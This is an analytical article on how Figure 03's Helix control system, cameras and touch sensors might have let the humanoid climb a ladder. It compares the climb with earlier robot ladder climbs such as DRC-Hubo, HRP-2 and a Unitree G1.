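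HRP-2's ankles contain a soft mechanism that absorbs shocks, and Vaillant and colleagues found that when the ankles bent slightly, the grippers could lose contact with the rungs. They estimated how far the ankles had bent and used this estimate to control the whole body. They also programmed the gripper to move towards the rung whenever the force on the gripper fell too low.

Because the limbs are connected, errors in one move also carry into the next. HRP-2's closed gripper left a large gap around the rung, so the robot could shift while holding on. In the static example, 2 cm of slack at the hands lets the body rotate backwards around the feet by about one degree, which moves the centre of mass 1.5 cm away from the ladder. A hand reaching for a rung 1.5 m above the feet then ends up 2.5 cm short. If it catches the rung only with its fingertips, the grip is weaker, the body may sag further,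 and the next reach begins from a worse position. Vaillant and colleagues saw such posture errors in their trials and warned that they could put the next rung out of reach.

Not every error grows in this way. A good grip removes part of the error, because a hand that closes properly around a rung ends up where the rung is, even if it started a centimetre too high. A foot's front-to-back position isn't corrected like this, because the foot can rest on the rung at any point along its sole. Errors in the robot's model of the ladder also persist. If the robot assumes a spacing of 30 cm and the real spacing is 31 cm, its target is 5 cm off after five rungs, more than the thickness of most rungs. A robot that finds each new rung by sight or touch can stop this error from building up.

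### How handholds can make a fall less likely

A ladder is safer than a staircase in one respect. Feet on stairs can only push, so a robot that tips backwards with no handrail in reach has to step back quickly or fall. A hand around a rung can pull, push and resist sideways forces without moving. When Vogel and colleagues pulled a rope tied to one front foot of their climbing robot, it braced itself with the hook on its other front foot.

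A strong human hand can support the whole body's weight. Armstrong and colleagues lowered 12 students on a platform while each held an overhead bar with one hand. On a horizontal bar like a rung, the students held an average of 105% of their body weight before losing their grip. On a vertical bar like a side rail, they held only 70%, because fingers cannot hook over it and the hand must rely on friction. A robot would probably also grip rungs more securely than rails.

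*Effects of upper body strength, hand placement and foot placement*, by Pliner, Seo and colleagues, describes a more realistic test in which a rung gave way under people's feet as they climbed a vertical ladder. The peak force on the safety harness averaged only 28% of body weight, so the climbers mostly held themselves up. People with stronger grips put less load on the harness, as did those who got a foot back onto a rung. But in four trials, a hand came off its rung. The harness also usually caught people before their grip failed completely, so the test does not show how many would have saved themselves without one.

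Whether a robot gets the same benefit depends on its hands. HRP-2's grippers sometimes opened when the robot pulled on them, and its engineers concluded that it needed new ones. If both of Figure 03's feet slipped at once, the load on its hands could briefly reach about twice the robot's weight, or 600 N for each hand. The published specifications don't show whether the hands could hold that much.

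## How Helix controls the whole body, according to Figure

A climbing robot needs one system to control its arms and legs together, and Figure built Helix 02 to do this. Figure's January 2026 announcement of the model is about kitchens and small objects and doesn't mention ladders. In the main demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, with 61 actions and, according to the company, no human help. When its hands were full, it closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot.

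The dishwasher demonstration is some evidence that the arms and legs can work together on a task, because a robot that lifts a door with one foot has to balance on the other while it holds the dishes. However, The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* pointed out that Figure gave no error rate or number of attempts, and that the dishes were plastic. The robot also never had to support its weight with its hands.

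### From an instruction to the motors

System 2 (S2), the slowest layer of Helix 02, takes in images and an instruction such as "Carry the bowls to the counter" and produces a nonverbal goal for System 1 (S1). In the first Helix model, this goal was a *latent vector*, a list of numbers whose meaning developed during training. Figure trained S2 and S1 together, so when S1 made a wrong movement, the training program could also adjust S2 to produce numbers containing the information S1 needed.

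Figure's *Helix*, the February 2025 paper on that first model, describes S2 as a freely available network with 7 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). Its developers had already trained it on images and text from the internet. 华尔街见闻 reported that Helix 02 also started from a network of this type, but Figure's January announcement doesn't give that network's size.

S2 does not plan footsteps or coordinate the arms and legs. On a ladder, its goal might be just "climb", and a lower layer would have to determine which hand or foot moves next.

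S1 combines this goal with images from the head and palm cameras, touch readings from the fingertips, and proprioception. It then sets a target for every joint, from the legs to the individual fingers, 200 times a second. In the first Helix, S1 controlled only the upper body. It also estimated how much of the task was complete, which made it easier to chain behaviours. A climbing robot needs something similar so that it stops at the top rung, but Figure hasn't said whether Helix 02 kept this estimate.

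System 0 (S0) sends commands to the actuators 1,000 times a second. Figure lists S0's inputs as the state of all the joints and the motion of the robot's base, meaning how the whole body is moving. Figure doesn't list S1's targets, but S0 must receive them in some form, because Figure also says in the announcement that S0 tracks them.

A joint target specifies a position, not how hard the hand pulls on a rung. If S1 sets the elbow to 90° and the elbow is already there, the target doesn't determine whether the hand pulls with 10 N or 150 N. In a simple controller, the motor acts like a spring, so the hand pulls harder the further it is from its target. If the stiffness is 10 N per millimetre, as in the earlier example of mismatched arms and legs, the hand pulls with 150 N when its target is 15 mm closer to the body than the rung lets it move.

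S0 can vary its response more than a spring can. It also receives data about the body's motion, so it could learn to make the robot pull harder when it starts to tip backwards. Figure describes the three layers as running "from pixels to torque", which suggests that S0 sets how hard each motor turns.

### The commands in a one-second reach

Suppose the robot takes one second to move a hand 30 cm to the next rung. The table shows how many commands each layer would issue in that time and how far the hand would move, on average, between commands. Figure hasn't published an S2 rate for Helix 02, so the table uses the 7 to 9 updates a second from Figure's February 2025 paper.

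| Layer | What it sends | Commands in one second | Hand movement between commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2 | A goal, to S1 | 7–9 | 33–43 mm |
| S1 | Joint targets, to S0 | 200 | 1.5 mm |
| S0 | Commands, to the actuators | 1,000 | 0.3 mm |

S1 could guide the hand onto a rung because it can correct the hand's path every 1.5 mm. S2's goals are too infrequent for this, since the hand moves more than the rung's 3 cm thickness between one goal and the next. S0 then issues five commands for each of S1's targets.

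Any useful response to a slip also has to come from S1 or S0. When people slipped forwards on a ladder, the slip typically began less than 0.2 seconds after the foot touched the rung. In that time S2 would produce one or two goals, S1 40 targets and S0 200 commands. If the robot lost every hold at once, it would fall about 10 cm in the longest gap between S2's goals but only about 0.1 mm between S1's targets.

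In the first Helix, S2 and S1 ran asynchronously. S2 kept writing its newest goal to shared memory and S1 read the latest one, so S1 always worked from a slightly old goal. Figure trained S1 with the same delay, so S1 was adapted to working this way. An old goal would do little harm during a climb, because "climb" remains the right goal until the robot reaches the top.

The layers run at different speeds partly because they differ in size. S0 has 10 million parameters. A simple network of that size needs roughly 20 million arithmetic operations for each command, or 20 billion a second at S0's rate of 1,000 commands a second, which a small onboard computer can manage. The first Helix's S2 had 700 times as many parameters, so running it at that rate would take at least 700 times as much computation.

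These rates don't give the robot's reaction time, because sensor readings take time to arrive, motors take time to build up torque, and S1 may compute several targets from the same camera image. Figure hasn't published the total delay between a slip and the robot's correction.

### How Figure trained S0

Figure trained S0 entirely in simulation, using over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement that software had *retargeted*, or fitted to the robot's joints. More than 200,000 simulated robots practised in parallel. At real-world speed, they would together accumulate about 23 years of practice every hour.

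Figure hasn't published the formula for its motion-tracking reward, but engineers often use one of this form:

reward = exp(−(*e*/σ)²)

Here *e* is the difference between the robot's joint angle and the recorded one, and σ determines how strict the reward is. If σ is 10°, the reward is 1 for a perfect match, 0.78 for an error of 5°, 0.37 for 10° and 0.02 for 20°. The training program adds up these rewards over many joints and moments.

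This formula has no term for balance, but the robot has to balance to score well. A robot that has fallen no longer matches a recording of someone walking, so it scores almost nothing from then on. The policy therefore learns to deviate slightly from the recording, for instance in the hip angle, when that keeps the robot upright. These deviations are often necessary because the robot's weight is distributed differently from a person's.

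A robot could score well by this measure and still fail on a ladder. If its arm is 65 cm long, a 5° error at the shoulder moves the hand by nearly 6 cm. The robot would still earn 78% of the reward for that joint, but its hand would miss a 3 cm rung. Joint angles also contain no information about force. A hand resting against a rung can have almost the same joint angles as one gripping it, but only the gripping hand can supply a 150 N pull.

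Engineers can deal with both problems by putting a ladder in the simulation. If the simulated robot misses a rung or holds it too loosely, it falls and loses its future reward. Without the ladder, a policy that tracked recordings of climbers would learn only to make climbing motions on a flat floor. The January announcement doesn't list the simulated environments or the properties that Figure varied between them in its domain randomization.

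### Why one network could replace 109,504 lines of code

Figure says that S0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ code. The older approach uses separate programs for walking and reaching, connected by a *state machine*, a program that switches between fixed modes.

Such code grows quickly because each mode and each switch between modes needs its own rules. A robot with six modes could need rules for up to 30 switches, counting each direction separately. Adding climbing as a seventh mode could require 12 more. Engineers avoid many of these switches by making the robot return to a standing position between tasks, which is one reason older robots pause so often, but a robot can't do this halfway up a ladder.

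With motion tracking, the desired movement is an input to the network, so engineers can add recordings instead of writing another controller. The recordings also include transitions between movements, such as a person reaching for a shelf while still taking a step.

Other researchers' results make this claim credible. In *BeyondMimic*, Liao, Truong and colleagues (2026) used one motion-tracking method with the same settings to teach a humanoid aerial cartwheels, spin kicks, flip kicks and sprinting. Earlier methods often needed separate tuning for each movement. They then added a second model that let them specify goals, switch tasks and combine movements. This arrangement is somewhat like the split between Figure's upper layers and S0. However, none of the four movements requires the robot to hold on to anything.

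The number of lines measures how much code Figure removed, not how many movements the robot can perform. The engineers now do much of their work on the recordings and the simulator, where a gap has the same effect as a missing mode and can be harder to find. Vaillant and colleagues could switch off HRP-2's walking stabilizer for their ladder climb because it was a separate program. S0's balancing behaviour is spread across 10 million parameters, so if it were wrong for a ladder, Figure would probably have to retrain the network.

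### The walking controller of March 2025

S0's precursor was the walking controller that Figure introduced for the Figure 02 robot in March 2025. At that time the company had one network for walking and another, the first Helix, for the upper body. The table compares the walking controller with S0.

| | Walking controller, March 2025 | S0, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Movements | Walking | Walking, turning, crouching, reaching and others |
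| Command it follows | A speed | Joint targets for the whole body |
| Main aim of the reward | To keep to the speed and walk like a person | To match recorded human movement |
| Simulated robots in parallel | Thousands | More than 200,000 |
| Part that runs 1,000 times a second | A torque feedback loop after the network | The network itself |

The most important change for a ladder is the type of command. The walking network received a speed and determined how to move the legs. S0 receives joint targets, so S1 has already determined much of that movement.

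Figure's April 2026 update gave S0 camera input and practice on simulated staircases, but Figure hasn't explained how the updated S0 works with S1's targets for the legs. If S1 had already set the correct hip, knee and ankle angles for every stair, S0 would have had less need to detect the stairs. Perhaps S0 only used the images to make small corrections to S1's targets. Or it may have followed a simpler command on the stairs, as the 2025 controller did on flat ground, and chosen its own footholds.

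### Two ways Helix could have controlled the climb

Figure hasn't said what kind of command S0 followed on the ladder. Its descriptions of Helix fit at least two arrangements, both of which are inferences.

S1 or another program could have sent S0 a simple direction command, equivalent to "up, slowly", and S0 could have computed the arm and leg movements. Figure could have trained S0 to do this by adding ladders of many sizes to the simulated staircases. That would explain how the company progressed from stairs to a ladder between April and August. It would also explain how the arms and legs stayed coordinated, since one network would have controlled both 1,000 times a second.

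Figure may already have had a way to send S0 such commands. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that Helix had learned to navigate cluttered places from first-person videos of people. A network that steers a robot through a room has to produce something like a direction and a speed, although it could express them as full joint targets.

The fingers are the main difficulty with this explanation. The January announcement includes individual fingers among S1's outputs. It describes S0's control as "full-body" without specifying whether that includes the fingers. If S0 climbed from a direction command, Figure could have handled the hands in several ways:

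- It could have trained S0 to move the fingers too. S0 would then have needed examples of gripping, either in the human recordings or through practice in simulation.
- S1 could have opened and closed the hands while S0 moved the arms. A hand moving at 30 cm per second covers the thickness of a 3 cm rung in 0.1 seconds. S1 sends 20 targets in that time, so it would be fast enough, but it would have to detect when S0 had brought the hand to the rung.
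- The fingers could have stayed in a fixed hook shape. On a steep ladder the hands mostly stop the body from falling backwards, and a hook over a rung can do that without squeezing. Vogel and colleagues' four-legged robot climbed with hooks. On video, a curled hand might look like a grip.

The other possibility is that S1 determined where the hands and feet should go. It would have used the cameras to find the next rung, set joint targets that brought a hand or foot there, and closed the fingers itself. S0 would have tracked those targets and kept the body steady. This arrangement is closest to the January description, and it explains how the fingers were controlled without an extra assumption. The robot could also have used its palm cameras and fingertip sensors, which Figure lists as inputs to S1 but not to S0.

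Toyota Research Institute has reported a similar arrangement on Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas, in which a single model directly controls the whole robot and treats its hands and feet almost identically. Atlas used it to walk, crouch and lift while packing and sorting objects. Treating hands and feet alike would suit a ladder, where the robot has to place both on rungs and put force through them.

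It is harder to explain how S1 would have learned to climb. The first Helix learned by imitating about 500 hours of teleoperation, in which people controlled the robots. On a ladder, an operator would have to guide the feet as well as the hands, and one mistake could make the robot fall. Figure could have used simulated climbs or videos of people instead. According to 华尔街见闻, Helix 02's demonstrations relied on data from the places where the robot would work. If that was also true of the climb, S1 may have learned on the ladder in the video.

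Even if S1 set all the targets, Figure would probably also have had to train S0 on ladders, or at least in postures where the hands support part of the body's weight. An S0 trained only on floors and stairs might have responded to a backward tilt by moving a foot back, where a ladder has no rung.

The April update makes it somewhat more likely that the arms and legs followed a direction command, because Figure had just used simulated terrain to teach S0 a related skill. The January announcement makes S1 the more likely controller of the fingers. The robot could have used both methods, but there isn't enough evidence to be confident about either.

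### What would settle the question

The most direct evidence would be a log of the commands that S0 received during the climb. Commands that gave only a direction and a speed would support the first arrangement, and commands that gave a full set of joint angles would support the second. The video doesn't show which one Figure used, because either could produce the same slow climb.

Figure could also interrupt S1 for half a second while a hand was moving between rungs. The hand would probably continue to the next rung if S0 were climbing from a direction command, but it would stop near the last target S1 sent if S0 were tracking S1's targets. Covering the palm cameras and fingertip sensors would be a weaker test. If the robot then gripped badly, S1 was probably controlling the fingers, because only S1 receives those readings. If the grip didn't change, S1 might still have been controlling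 the fingers using the head cameras.

Training records would also help. S0 would probably have trained on simulated ladders in either arrangement, but recordings of people teleoperating a robot up a ladder would point to S1. Figure hasn't said whether its human movement data included anyone climbing. If only a thousandth of the 1,000 hours showed climbing, that would still be an hour, which could provide many examples of ladder movements.

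Figure has also not said whether it trained a separate policy for the climb, as it did for the jump into molten steel. A separate policy could have the same design as S0 and run at the same speed. If Figure did train one, the climb would be weak evidence about what the general S0 can do, and something would still have to switch the robot from walking to climbing.

It is also unknown which version of Helix controlled the robot during the climb. The version matters most if S1 chose the handholds and footholds, because Helix 2.5, unlike Helix 02, was first trained on recordings of human activity, which may have included people climbing ladders.

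## How the robot could see and feel the rungs

Figure 03 had to find the rungs with its own sensors, whichever layer of Helix was guiding its limbs, unless engineers had entered their positions beforehand. Figure's most relevant published account of this is a short passage near the end of its April 2026 announcement, *Ramping Figure 03 Production*, which is mostly about how quickly its factory builds robots.

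### The April 2026 update to S0

Until this update, S0 used only proprioception, so the robot could not detect a step until its foot hit it. A stereo model now takes colour images from the head cameras, estimates distance by comparing two views of the same scene, and produces a three-dimensional representation of the surroundings. S0 receives this representation along with proprioception.

Figure trained the updated S0 by reinforcement learning in simulation, on thousands of randomized terrains. The same network then managed real stairs with no further training. Figure says the method needed no calibration for particular settings or adjustments by operators, and worked in varying light. It also says the robot kept the human-like gait and the ability to recover that it had on flat ground.

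Figure gave no success rate or dimensions for the stairs. It also didn't describe the form of the three-dimensional representation, its resolution or how often the robot updates it. S0 sends 1,000 commands a second, far more than the images a camera normally takes in that time. If the cameras took 50 images a second, S0 would send 20 commands per image and would depend on proprioception for anything that happened between images.

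The claim about stairs is credible, because other groups have had similar results. *Gait-Adaptive Perceptive Humanoid Locomotion with Real-Time Under-Base Terrain Reconstruction* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1.65 m humanoid that went up and down stairs, forwards and backwards, using a depth camera. Skild AI's *One Model, Any Scenario* (2025) describes a policy that turns camera images and joint readings directly into motor commands. The policy placed a humanoid's feet correctly on stairs only 3 cm deeper than the foot. Like Figure, Skild AI published no success rate.

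### How the August press reports extended the claim

Figure called stairs "only the first use case" and described the underlying capability as general. Humanoid Guide and TechRepublic, not Figure, added ladders to the list of terrains in August.

The articles also broadened Figure's claim about transfer from simulation to reality. Figure made the claim about stairs, but the articles said that learned behaviours in general transfer to real robots without extra calibration, which a reader would naturally take to include ladder climbing. Humanoid Guide added that the company expected more precise foot placement, better balance and smoother movement, but Figure's April text does not list these benefits.

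These reports seem to be based on the April announcement, so they add little evidence that Figure trained the updated S0 on ladders. Humanoid Guide noted that Figure had not released enough detail to judge what the training covered.

### Whether the updated S0 made the climb

The timing suggests it did, since Figure announced the update about three months before the video. Figure also said the same design would suit a much broader class of behaviours in which the robot's surroundings matter. Extending the training to ladders would be fairly simple, at least for the feet. Engineers can get a crude ladder from a program that generates staircases if they make the stairs steeper and the treads narrower, and leave the gaps between the treads open.

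A single policy can also learn many kinds of terrain. *UniPoint* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy on eight of them, including stairs, gaps, stepping stones and high platforms. On a real humanoid 1.75 m tall, the policy crossed 100 cm gaps and climbed 70 cm platforms without switching modes. Its training used 4,096 simulated robots in parallel. Figure used more than 200,000 for the original S0, so it probably had enough computing power to add ladders.

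The main reason for doubt is that training on stairs can teach a robot to avoid the footholds it needs on a ladder. Li and colleagues' training program checks 21 points under each sole, in a grid spaced about 4 cm apart, and penalizes the robot for every point where the surface is more than 11 cm below the sole. This teaches the robot to put its whole foot on the stair. When the researchers removed the penalty, the success rate on simulated stairs fell from 99% to 92%. A 3 cm rung running across the foot can support at most three of the 21 points, so even a perfect foothold on a ladder would incur 86% of the maximum penalty. Figure hasn't published its reward function for stairs, but if it includes a similar penalty, the engineers would have had to change it for the ladder.

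Practice on stairs also would not teach S0 to grip or pull. Figure wrote that the gap between simulation and reality was no longer the bottleneck, but only for "this class of behavior". Engineers can simulate a stair mainly from its shape and how slippery it is, but for a grip they also have to model how soft fingers deform around a rung and how much force the hand can hold before it opens.

The robot therefore probably did not climb the ladder using the April version of S0. Figure may well have added ladders to the training of a later version, but it has not confirmed that one exists.

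### How accurately stereo cameras measure distance

Two cameras side by side record a nearby object in slightly different positions. People can see the same effect by holding up a finger and closing one eye, then the other. The finger seems to jump sideways, and it jumps further when it is closer. In a pair of camera images, the size of the jump in pixels is the *disparity*, *d*. If the cameras are a distance *b* apart and have a focal length of *f* pixels, an object at distance *z* has a disparity of:

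*d* = *fb*/*z*

The robot can measure *d* and calculate the distance as *z* = *fb*/*d*. A small error in the disparity, δ*d*, then produces an error in the distance of about:

δ*z* = *z*²δ*d*/(*fb*)

The error in the estimated distance grows with the square of the distance. When the distance doubles, the disparity halves, so the same half-pixel mistake causes twice the percentage error. Because the distance is also twice as long, the error is four times as large.

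The table uses an assumed focal length of 600 pixels, camera spacing of 6 cm and disparity error of half a pixel. Figure hasn't published these values for its head cameras.

| Distance from the cameras | Disparity | Error in distance | Thickness of a 3 cm rung in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 72 pixels | 3.5 mm | 36 pixels |
| 1.0 m | 36 pixels | 14 mm | 18 pixels |
| 1.2 m | 30 pixels | 20 mm | 15 pixels |
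| 1.5 m | 24 pixels | 31 mm | 12 pixels |

The error is about a tenth of the rung's thickness at the next handhold, roughly 0.5 m from the robot's head, and as large as the full thickness at the feet, roughly 1.5 m from the head.

The real cameras' error may be smaller or larger than this. Placing the cameras 12 cm apart would halve it. Figure 03's wider field of view could increase it, because if the image has no more pixels than before, each pixel covers more of the scene and *f* is smaller.

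Stereo error is mostly along the line of sight, while half a pixel sideways is only about 1 mm at 1.5 m. When the robot looks straight ahead at a rung, an error in distance changes how far forward the hand has to reach, but when it looks down at its feet, the same error changes how high it has to lift the foot. The toes hit the front of the rung if the foot is 3 cm too low, whereas a foot 3 cm too high only has to come down a little further, so a sensible policy would aim high and lower the foot until it touches.

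Horizontal rungs are also awkward for side-by-side cameras. To measure disparity, a stereo program searches sideways for the same spot in both images. On a smooth horizontal bar, every spot looks like its neighbours, so many matches fit equally well. The ends of the rung and any scratches help identify the right match, and a trained network can also use the overall shape of the ladder. Zhao and colleagues, whose humanoid climbed ladders, used a trained stereo model because it gave cleaner results than the camera's own depth readings.

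### Why a height map suits stairs but loses rungs

A stereo model can estimate a distance for every pixel, which is more detail than a walking policy usually needs. Most humanoids that walk using cameras rely on either depth images or height maps, according to *Global-Local Attention Decomposition for Terrain Encoding in Humanoid Perceptive Locomotion* (2026). A height map stores one height for each square in a grid covering the ground.

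This works well for stairs because each point on the ground has only one tread above it, and a tread 25 cm deep spans five squares of a 5 cm grid. The robot can use the map to find the edge of the tread and the height of the next one.

Rungs are narrower than the squares. *ADAPT* (2026) lists three recent humanoid controllers that use 10 cm squares. Even in a 5 cm square, a 3 cm rung covers 60% of the area. If the program averages the heights in the square, a rung 1.2 m above the floor appears at 72 cm. If it takes the highest point, the height is right but the rung appears 5 cm deep, so a foot near the edge of the square might miss it.

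On a vertical ladder, the rungs are also directly above one another, so the map can store only one of their heights. On a ladder leaning at 75.5°, adjacent rungs are 7.5 cm apart horizontally, so they would fall in different 5 cm squares but could share a 10 cm one. A ship's ladder is much easier to map, because its treads are at least 10 cm deep and the slope separates them. If Figure's ladder was a ship's ladder, an ordinary height map might have been enough to guide the feet.

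An ordinary height map lacks information that the hands need to climb any ladder. A rung and a solid wall of the same height produce the same number in the map, but the robot can curl its fingers only under the rung. *PASSAGE* (2026) uses a three-layer map, which can record the top of an object, its underside and a surface below it. That would be enough for a single overhead beam, but five rungs above one another have ten tops and undersides in total, so the map would miss most of them.

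Li and colleagues tested how much worse a robot performs when its map leaves out thin objects. Their humanoid had to cross upright plates much thinner than the length of its foot. In simulation, a policy that sampled ground heights succeeded 18% of the time, while their own policy, which received three-dimensional points, succeeded 99.8% of the time. On the real robot, a policy with a height map failed completely on the plates. These success rates don't apply directly to ladders, because the robot stepped over the plates instead of standing on them. However, Zhao and colleagues also think height maps are too imprecise for rungs.

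More detailed representations need more computation. One controller listed in *ADAPT* divides space into small cubes and has 40,960 input values, compared with 225 for two of the height maps. If all 40,960 values fed directly into a network layer with 256 units, the layer would have over 10 million parameters, as many as the entire original S0. Engineers can avoid this by using a network with fewer parameters or a smaller input. Li and colleagues, for example, randomly sampled 80 points from each of the last five frames. But none of their points were more than about 1.1 m above the ground, which is too low for most of the rungs a climber reaches for.

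Figure's "3D representation" could be a height map, a set of points, a grid of cubes or something else. If S0 used a height map on stairs, Figure would probably have had to replace it before the robot could find the rungs of a steep ladder.

### Guiding the hands

The next handhold is the easiest part of the ladder for the head cameras to find because it is close to the head and nothing blocks the view until the arm comes up. The hand then blocks the view of the rung it is reaching for, and the cameras never show the back of the rung, where the fingertips have to go.

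The palm camera could help with the last 10 or 20 cm of the reach. If the hand is too high or too low, the rung appears off-centre in the image. The robot could estimate distance from the rung's apparent size, since a bar looks twice as thick at 10 cm as at 20 cm, but it can't measure distance by stereo with one camera. Once the hand closes, the rung probably blocks most of the view.

The robot may not need the palm camera, because a grip tolerates small errors. If the open fingers leave a gap of 7 cm, a 3 cm rung can be 2 cm off-centre in either direction and still fit. The estimated stereo error at this distance is only 3.5 mm. Other errors add to it. For example, if the body is rising at 10 cm per second and the latest image is 50 milliseconds old, the rung's calculated position is wrong by 5 mm unless the robot corrects for its own movement. Even with these errors, the head cameras alone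 could probably bring the hand to the rung.

### Guiding the feet

The feet are harder to guide because they are further from the head cameras and Figure hasn't described any camera near them. When the robot lifts a foot to a rung 30 cm higher, that rung is about 1.2 m from the head, where the stereo error is about 20 mm. An error of 1° in the head's estimated angle moves the rung's calculated position by another 21 mm.

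The robot's chest, arms and thighs can also block its view downwards, and the knee rises just as the foot approaches the rung. Song and colleagues mounted their depth camera under their robot's body, but the legs still hid parts of the ground, so they trained a network to fill in the missing parts of the height map 50 times a second. This is fairly safe on stairs, since a tread usually continues on either side of the leg. But if the legs hide a whole ladder rung, the image may contain nothing to show that the rung is there.

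Li and colleagues prepared their policy for blocked views by removing the points that the robot's body would hide in simulation. They also added random position errors of about 2 cm, similar to the stereo error for the next foothold. A policy can learn to walk well despite errors of this size, but the smallest stepping stones in their training were 35 cm across. On a 3 cm rung, a 2 cm error could make the foot miss.

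On a long ladder, the robot could place its feet by remembering where its hands had held each rung, provided it had kept track of its own movement since then. If its hands are 1.2 m above its feet and the rungs are 30 cm apart, its feet reach a rung four steps after its hands held it. Memory of this kind would help less on Figure's short ladder, where the feet might use mainly low rungs that the hands had never touched. The robot would have to remember those from its approach, when its cameras could see them clearly from further away.

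A slow climb also makes it harder for the robot to remember where the rungs are. Song and colleagues criticise walking policies that infer the ground under the feet from a short history of forward-facing images, because the robot can lose track of the ground after slowing down or stopping. At three seconds per rung, the robot would have to remember a handhold for 12 seconds before stepping on it. The five frames in Li and colleagues' policy cover only a fraction of a second. Figure hasn't said how much S0 remembers.

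Rungs are normally evenly spaced, so the robot could instead measure the spacing of the rungs near its head and calculate where the lower ones are. A ladder with one low rung out of place would test this, because a robot that relied on even spacing would misplace its foot.

### What the robot could feel after contact

Once a hand or foot touches the ladder, the robot can get information from that contact as well as from its cameras. Fingers stop sooner when they close around a rung than when they close on air, so the positions of the finger joints can show whether the hand is holding something.

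The fingertip sensors could detect the first light touch. Figure says they are precise enough for Helix to recognise a slip before it happens, but it says this about handling objects. The smallest force Figure says they can detect is the weight of three grams, or about 0.03 newtons. The steady pull on each hand in the earlier vertical ladder example was 75 newtons, about 2,500 times as much, and Figure has not published the largest force the sensors can measure. In a firm grip on a rung, much of the load would also fall on the inner parts of the fingers, away from the sensors.

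The feet contain charging coils, but Figure hasn't mentioned a touch sensor in them. Without one, the robot would have to feel a foothold through its leg joints. Suppose a foot carries 300 newtons and the rung is 13 cm in front of the ankle. The ankle has to supply a torque of 300 × 0.13 = 39 newton-metres to stop the heel from dropping. If only the toes are on the rung, 17 cm in front of the ankle, the torque rises to 51 newton-metres. A robot that measures both load and torque can therefore calculate where the rung is under its foot.

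This method locates a foothold poorly when the foot presses lightly. If the torque measurement is wrong by 3 newton-metres, the calculated position is wrong by 1 cm when the foot carries 300 newtons, but by 10 cm when it carries only 30. A light press can show that something is under the foot, but the robot can locate it precisely only after putting a lot of weight on it.

A policy could learn to respond to such readings without doing the calculation explicitly, if it receives them. Figure lists the full-body joint state as an input to S0 but doesn't specify whether this includes torque. The 2025 walking controller used torque feedback on Figure 02, so Figure could already measure or estimate torque on its previous robot.

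The table shows which of these kinds of information Figure has reported for each layer.

| Information | Possible use on a ladder | Reported for S0 | Reported for S1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-camera images | Finding rungs before contact | Yes, since April 2026 | Yes |
| Palm-camera images | Guiding the hand at close range | No | Yes |
| Fingertip touch | Detecting first contact or a slip | No | Yes |
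| Joint positions and body motion | Detecting that a limb has stopped against a rung | Yes | Yes |
| Joint torque | Estimating the load and the rung's position under the foot | Not specified | Not specified |
| Touch sensors in the soles | Checking a foothold | No | No |
| Remembered rung positions | Placing a foot when the body blocks the view | No | No |

Whether S0 or S1 controlled the feet matters less than which one controlled the hands, because either layer would have had to rely mainly on the head cameras and joint readings to place the feet.

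## What published ladder-climbing experiments show

Several groups have published experiments in which robots climb ladders. In the early ones, engineers gave the robot a model of the ladder, and a program planned its movements. By June 2026, a small humanoid that had practised only in simulation could climb up and down using a camera and its joint readings.

### Climbs that relied on a model of the ladder

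In December 2013, 16 teams entered robots in the DARPA Robotics Challenge trials. Climbing an industrial ladder was one of the eight tasks, and DARPA (2013) named SCHAFT the best team at it. According to Vaillant and colleagues, every team chose the least steep ladder, which was set at 60° and resembled a staircase.

People directed the robots remotely. Communications of the ACM reported that the organisers deliberately weakened the connection by cutting its bandwidth and adding delays. In *DRC-Hubo*, Luo, Zhang and Hauser report that their robot climbed eight of the nine rungs and then missed a handhold. The weak connection limited the video, so the operators could not see the mistake. They told the robot to take the next step, and it fell. The next day, a second team used the same strategy and reached the top.

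*Robust ladder-climbing with a humanoid robot* (2014) describes a planner that takes a model of the ladder and produces a whole-body climbing motion for DRC-Hubo. A second program let the limbs give way slightly, so that small errors in the model did not ruin a contact. People decided when to take each step, and in one rehearsal they also noticed and corrected an error. Luo and colleagues describe DRC-Hubo as able to climb ladders autonomously, but it was autonomous only in how it moved, and it needed a prior map.

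In 2014, HRP-2 climbed a harder ladder with less human involvement. The ladder was vertical, with rungs 17 mm thick and 30 cm apart. A planner used exact models of the robot and the ladder to choose every contact in advance. During the climb, a controller kept recalculating the joint movements, typically in about a millisecond each time.

Vaillant and colleagues tested the climb in three stages. They first played the whole motion with the robot hanging in the air, to check that it would not hit itself. Then they replayed it on the ladder without feedback, while a person steadied the robot and helped it keep its grip. With this help, it could climb the entire ladder. In the last stage, the controller used feedback and nobody intervened. The robot climbed up and down, but it could not get past two rungs because its arm could not reach far enough for the next move. Vaillant, Kheddar and colleagues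 later concluded in *Multi-contact vertical ladder climbing with an HRP-2 humanoid* (2016) that the robot had the reach and power for real industrial ladders.

*Humanoid Robot RHP Friends* (2024) describes a more recent planned climb, in which a humanoid for nursing homes went up a step-ladder, holding the handrails, to turn on a light. A planner generated the motion, and a stabilising controller kept the robot balanced while it followed the plan. At the top, the robot switched to teleoperation so that a person could use it to work the switch in a breaker box. It then switched back to the climbing controller and came down.

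Planned climbs could be slow. Vogel and colleagues mention one humanoid that, like DRC-Hubo, combined a motion planner with a compliance controller. It took seven minutes to climb five rungs, an average of 84 seconds per rung.

### Whether Figure 03 was the first

Other humanoids had climbed ladders without human help, in any ordinary sense of the phrase, before Figure 03 did, so Geekweek was wrong to call it the first. Adcock's post did not make that claim. The table compares the earlier climbs with Figure's. They include the June 2026 climbs by a Unitree G1, a small commercial humanoid, in Zhao and colleagues' *LadderMan*.

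| Robot | Ladder | Basis for placing hands and feet | People's part in the climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC-Hubo, 2013 | 60°, eight of nine rungs | A model of the ladder | Decided when to take the next step |
| HRP-2, 2014 | Vertical, two rungs | A model of the ladder | None in the final trials |
| RHP Friends, 2024 | A step-ladder, up and down | A planned motion | Operated the robot only for the job at the top |
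| Unitree G1, June 2026 | Three ladders at about 65–69° | Camera images | Chose "up" or "down" |
| Figure 03, August 2026 | Short, angle not disclosed | Not disclosed | None, according to Figure |

Robots had climbed ladders without help before Adcock's video, whether "help" means holding the robot or controlling its limbs. DRC-Hubo climbed without anybody holding it in 2013. HRP-2 climbed only two rungs without anybody controlling its limbs in 2014, and RHP Friends completed a whole climb that way. The G1 also did not need people to measure the ladder for it. Zhao and colleagues published the G1 results about two months before Adcock's video.

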